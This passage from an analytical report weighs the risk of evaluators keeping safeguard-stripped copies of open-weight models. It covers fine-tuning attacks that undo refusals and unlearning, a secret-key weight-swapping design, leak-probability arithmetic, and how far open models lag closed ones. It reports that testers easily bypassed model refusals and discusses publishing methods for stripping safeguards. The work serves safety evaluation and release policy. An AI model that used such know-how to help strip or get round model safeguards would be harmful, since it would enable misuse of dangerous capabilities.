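The remaining support comes from separate lines of work. Tamirisa and colleagues, and later O'Brien and colleagues, tried to make conversion harder. Charnock and colleagues warn that deeper access for evaluators creates more opportunities for leaks and misuse. The fourth premise rests on Tse and colleagues' reasoning that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible.

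### If the evaluator can break it, who else can?

Most safeguards trained into finished models do not satisfy the first premise, because outside teams have undone them within several hundred training steps. Tse and colleagues cite unlearning methods that failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Ordinary refusals are even weaker. When the UK AI Security Institute tested recent open-weight models on computer security, the models' safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily bypassed these refusals. An evaluator's refusal-stripped copy of such a model therefore adds almost no hazard.

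The first two premises are also in tension. An evaluator who breaks a safeguard using public data and $100 of computing has shown that anyone else with $100 could break it too. The argument is therefore strongest when the evaluator has something outsiders cannot get, such as an earlier copy of the model or training data that only experts could assemble.

The difficulty of conversion also depends on who attempts it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes describing possible misusers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. A safeguard that takes rare biological data to remove might stop a rich group with no biologists, but not a poor group with two biologists and several years.

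Once somebody publishes a stripped copy, others can use it, so a safeguard mainly has to stop the people who would publish one. If only an intelligence agency can strip a model, and it keeps its copy secret, the first premise still holds for everybody else, and a leak from the evaluator would still do great harm.

### What the evaluator's copy contains

Data filtering makes the first premise more plausible but complicates the second. Stripping the refusals from a filtered model releases little hazardous knowledge, so the hazard is in a variant with that knowledge restored, or in an unfiltered version of the model if the developer has trained one.

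| Safeguard on the public model | What gives the evaluator the full ability | Who has it before the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training or tamper-resistant training | Stripping the model, or an earlier copy | The developer has the earlier copy |
| Filtered training data | A restored variant or an unfiltered twin | Nobody, unless the developer trained a twin |
| Removable modules | The missing module | The developer |
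| A secret key | The key | The developer and authorised users |

An evaluator who restores the missing knowledge to a filtered model may create a hazardous version that did not exist before. Skipping this step avoids that hazard, but the evaluator then learns less about the worst case. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, and such an actor might well add the missing knowledge.

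A stripped copy of a filtered model may still be dangerous if it can look things up. Casper and colleagues think that models, like people, may search a field's literature better when they already know the field, but they know of no direct test on large models. If a model without the filtered knowledge did nearly as well with a search tool as a model that had it, stripping its refusals would still release considerable hazardous capability. Anthropic acknowledges that the overlap between harmful and useful knowledge could be a problem for removable modules as well as for filtering. Roland and colleagues note that, after removal, larger models are still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects in absolute terms, even though they fall further behind an ordinary model of the same size.

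### When the dangerous part is a small file

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, describe a design that would concentrate hazard to an extreme degree, although they do not discuss hazard shares. They train a single set of weights that works in two arrangements. The public arrangement is an ordinary language model. A secret key lists which components to swap between layers to get a second model with additional abilities. These components hold about 5% of the weights.

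The developer first trains both arrangements on public data, in a way that teaches the public one to rely mainly on the other 95% of the weights. The developer then freezes that 95% and trains the rest on restricted material, using the keyed arrangement, to reduce the loss

L = L_private + β × D

L_private is the keyed model's error on the restricted material. D measures how far the public model's predictions have drifted from what they were before this stage, and β is the weight on that drift.

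In tests on a 650-million-parameter model, only the keyed version learned Spanish. A smaller keyed model memorised 400 invented biographies perfectly, while its public version recalled none. El Feghali and colleagues then fine-tuned the public version on half of the biographies, as an attacker with some of the data might. It learned that half but recovered nothing from the other half. Accuracy also stayed near zero until an attacker had more than 90% of the key.

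They calculate that the key for a model with 100 billion parameters would take up about 270 kilobytes. The model's weights would take up about 200 gigabytes, more than 700,000 times as much. A thief would need only the key, because the weights would already be public. The developer could not change the lock on copies already downloaded.

However, invented biographies are easy to keep secret, because nobody can look up an imaginary person's salary or work it out from another's. Much of virology is published, so an attacker without the key could try to teach it to the public model, as with a filtered model. El Feghali and colleagues tested only small models and three kinds of attack, and offer no formal proof of security. The restricted training also leaves statistical traces that partly reveal which weights the key moves.

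### Remote access, deletion and the developer's own copy

Evaluators and developers can do the most about the third premise. Charnock and colleagues consider evaluators unlikely to leak information. Testing through an API reduces the risk further, and an evaluator who holds a copy of the model can delete it when the work is done.

A developer can require remote access only for what it controls, which excludes weights that are already public. But if an outsider can make a copy with ordinary means, misusers usually can too, so most copies worth stealing come from the developer, who can attach conditions to them. The main exception is a restored variant that an outside team builds with rare data.

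Even when the developer already has an unsafeguarded copy, as is often the case, the evaluator's copy can add substantially to the risk of a leak. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of leaking. The chance that at least one leaks is 1.99%, so the evaluator has added 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as if the developer had no copy. If the developer's chance is only 0.1%, the evaluator's copy accounts for about 90% of the risk. The evaluator adds little risk if it works on the developer's copy through an API, or if one break-in would have taken both copies.

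A working safeguard makes every unsafeguarded copy more hazardous to lose, including the developer's, not just the evaluator's. Hazard is concentrated in the evaluator's copy only if that copy is less secure than the others or is the only one.

### How soon a substitute arrives

The fourth premise can hold only for a limited time, because other open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon Ergo was 177. The lag in computer security seems to be longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on its measure, six to seven months behind the best closed models.

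A safeguard on one developer's model achieves little if an equally capable rival model lacks one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly.

A substitute may also be cheaper to run. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack would cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was clearly weaker at these attacks, but an attacker could make about seventy attempts with it for the price of one with either Anthropic model, and so may not need the best model.

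Average lags can mislead when progress comes in jumps. The institute warned that its measured gap of four to seven months did not predict whether open models would match the large advances that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, released that July, performed significantly below the newest closed models. The gap also depends on the task. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short exercises and nearly seven on long attacks. A leaked variant could therefore have no substitute for the newest and hardest tasks, even while open models match it on everything else.

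If every developer of strong open models adopted a working safeguard, the fourth premise would hold for much longer. Each evaluator's variant would become more hazardous, though the world would be safer overall.

### A safeguard that holds for two years

In another invented example, all would-be misusers together would do 10 units of harm a month with a model's full capability. The safeguard holds for 24 months after release, and during that time only 5% of misusers can convert the model, so they do 0.5 units a month. At month 24 somebody breaks the safeguard and publishes the result, giving everyone the full capability from then on. The evaluator made a stripped copy three months before release.

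If that copy leaks while the safeguard holds, the other 95% of misusers get a model they could not make themselves and do an extra 9.5 units of harm a month until month 24. Before release, outsiders have no version of the model, so a leak adds the full 10 units a month. The last column shows the case where a rival publishes an equally capable model without a safeguard at month 6.

| When the copy leaks | Extra harm, no rival | Extra harm, rival at month 6 |
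|---|---|---|
| Three months before release | 258 | 87 |
| At release | 228 | 57 |
| Month 6 | 171 | 0 |
| Month 12 | 114 | 0 |
| Month 23 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Month 24 or later | 0 | 0 |

A leak would do the most harm as soon as the copy exists, before the public has the model. That harm then falls even though the safeguard stays just as strong, because less time remains in which the leaked copy is better than what misusers have. It reaches zero when the safeguard breaks or a substitute arrives, whichever comes first. The actual decline would probably be less tidy, because a few groups might break the safeguard privately before anyone published a copy, or the substitute might match the model at only some tasks.

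Early deletion therefore prevents more harm than its timing suggests. If a leak is equally likely in every month after release and there is no rival, the hazard that remains at month t is proportional to

(24 − t)²

Half of the hazard after release comes in the first seven months. An evaluator who deletes the copy at month 3 removes about 77% of that hazard, while deleting it at month 12 removes only 25%. But Charnock and colleagues note that other researchers need continued access to the same model to replicate results.

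A leak is as final as a release because nobody can recall the copies. If the evaluator's copy leaks at month 6, the extra 171 units of harm follow over the next 18 months. When the safeguard breaks at month 24, the leaked copy no longer gives anyone an advantage, but the harm it has done remains. The copy was therefore worth guarding until then, even if it has no extra value in month 25.

The leak would also leave defenders less time to prepare. If they used the two years well, misusers might do much less than 10 units of harm per month once the safeguard broke. A leak at month 6 would give misusers the full capability before defenders had finished most of their preparation.

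### Total harm can still fall

Concentration is no reason to avoid building safeguards. In the example without a rival, releasing the model with no safeguard would cause 240 units of harm over two years. With the safeguard, outsiders cause 12 units. If the evaluator keeps the copy for the whole period and it has a 0.1% chance of leaking each month, it adds about 2.7 units after release, for a total of about 14.7. The copy then accounts for nearly 19% of the hazard, but total harm is still about 94% lower than without the safeguard.

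This comparison assumes that the developer would have released the model either way. Tse and colleagues recommend basing release decisions on the remaining risk, which for open-weight models depends largely on how durable the safeguards are. A developer who trusts a new safeguard might publish a model that it would otherwise have kept closed. Outsiders would then do 12 additional units of harm, and far more after month 24. Tse and colleagues want developers to report the wide uncertainty in such estimates and carry it into later decisions. The evaluator's copy may reveal that the model is too dangerous to release on those terms.

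### Guarding a copy that may prove worthless

There is a case for guarding the variant as if the next safeguard will hold, even though an evaluator might expect it to fail as past ones have. If it fails at once, the evaluator has spent some money and effort protecting something of little value, but nobody can undo a leak of the variant if the safeguard holds.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the safeguard holds for two years and a 90% chance that it fails on the day of release. Careful storage cuts the chance of a leak at release from 1% to 0.1%. The expected harm it prevents is

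0.9% × 10% × 228 ≈ 0.21 units

That is a tenth of what it would prevent if the safeguard were certain to hold. Encryption, remote access and prompt deletion could easily be worthwhile.

But strict custody can also reduce the quality of testing. Suppose it makes evaluators so slow, or leaves them with so little access, that in one case in 1,000 they fail to notice a danger that would have stopped the release. The expected harm is then

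0.1% × (90% × 240 + 10% × 12) ≈ 0.22 units

So a very small loss in the quality of testing can cancel the whole benefit. The inputs are invented, but the comparison shows why an evaluator should not assume that every extra precaution is free of drawbacks.

Independent evaluators have little time to spare. The European Union's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week or less. Some secure computing arrangements for sharing models also require every party to be online at the same time. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

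*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) recommends fine-tuning to auditors as one way to find dormant harmful abilities, so a ban on fine-tuning by outsiders would be especially damaging.

Developers could also misuse the argument by citing the danger of leaks as a reason to keep outside testers away, and nobody could then check their claim that the safeguard works. Casper and colleagues already worry that the lack of common tampering tests gives developers an incentive to pass evaluations with superficial safeguards.

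The strongest protection should therefore go to whatever outsiders would find hardest to reproduce: a developer's unsafeguarded version of a leading model, a module or key missing from the released model, or a restored variant built with rare data. Protection should begin when the copy is made, because the weeks before release are the most dangerous. A stripped copy of a model whose refusals anyone can remove needs much less protection. Evaluators can relax the rules once they have tested a public substitute and found it just as capable at the dangerous task. Expecting a substitute to appear soon is a weaker reason to relax them, because a leak in the meantime would be permanent.

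### Publishing the means of making a variant

An evaluator who keeps the variant secure can still reveal how to make another. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* warns that techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities could help a bad actor do the same with similar models, and that others could fine-tune their own models on test datasets. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls some work on assessing dangerous capabilities an area of mutual interest, but cautions that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

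In the earlier case of a two-year safeguard without a rival, if an evaluator publishes a complete method on the day of release, the share of misusers who can convert the model rises from 5% to 50%. Misusers then do 5 units of harm a month instead of 0.5, which adds 108 units over two years. A stripped copy with a 1% chance of leaking that day adds only about 2.3 units of expected harm. Publishing the method lowers the copy's marginal hazard to 1.2 units, because fewer people would now need the copy, so an evaluator who tracked only that number would think the situation had improved.

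A good fine-tuning dataset or technique may also work on the next model release, whereas rivals will eventually overtake a leaked model. Deleting the model doesn't remove the risk that its dataset or technique will be reused, so evaluators also need to protect their fine-tuning records. Charnock and colleagues warn that custom datasets and ways of getting around safeguards could aid misuse if evaluators store them badly.

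Secrecy can also increase the hazard. Developers learned that RepNoise and TAR were weak from other researchers, who attacked these safeguards and published the results. Without those results, companies might have released dangerous models behind safeguards that did not work, and capable attackers could have found the same weaknesses on their own. Republishing a well-known method adds little hazard, but a new technique or a dataset that took experts months to assemble could make conversion easier for thousands of people.

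Researchers can often publish the finding and withhold the means, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered documents and Maiwald and colleagues with their fine-tuning code. This leaves some risk, because an attacker can learn from the finding alone that the effort can succeed. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* cites a remark that no secret about nuclear weapons was worth more in the 1940s than the knowledge that such a bomb could work. Outside teams have already broken some types of safeguard many times, so attackers already know that those types can be broken. News of the first successful attack on a safeguard that had held could still be useful to them.
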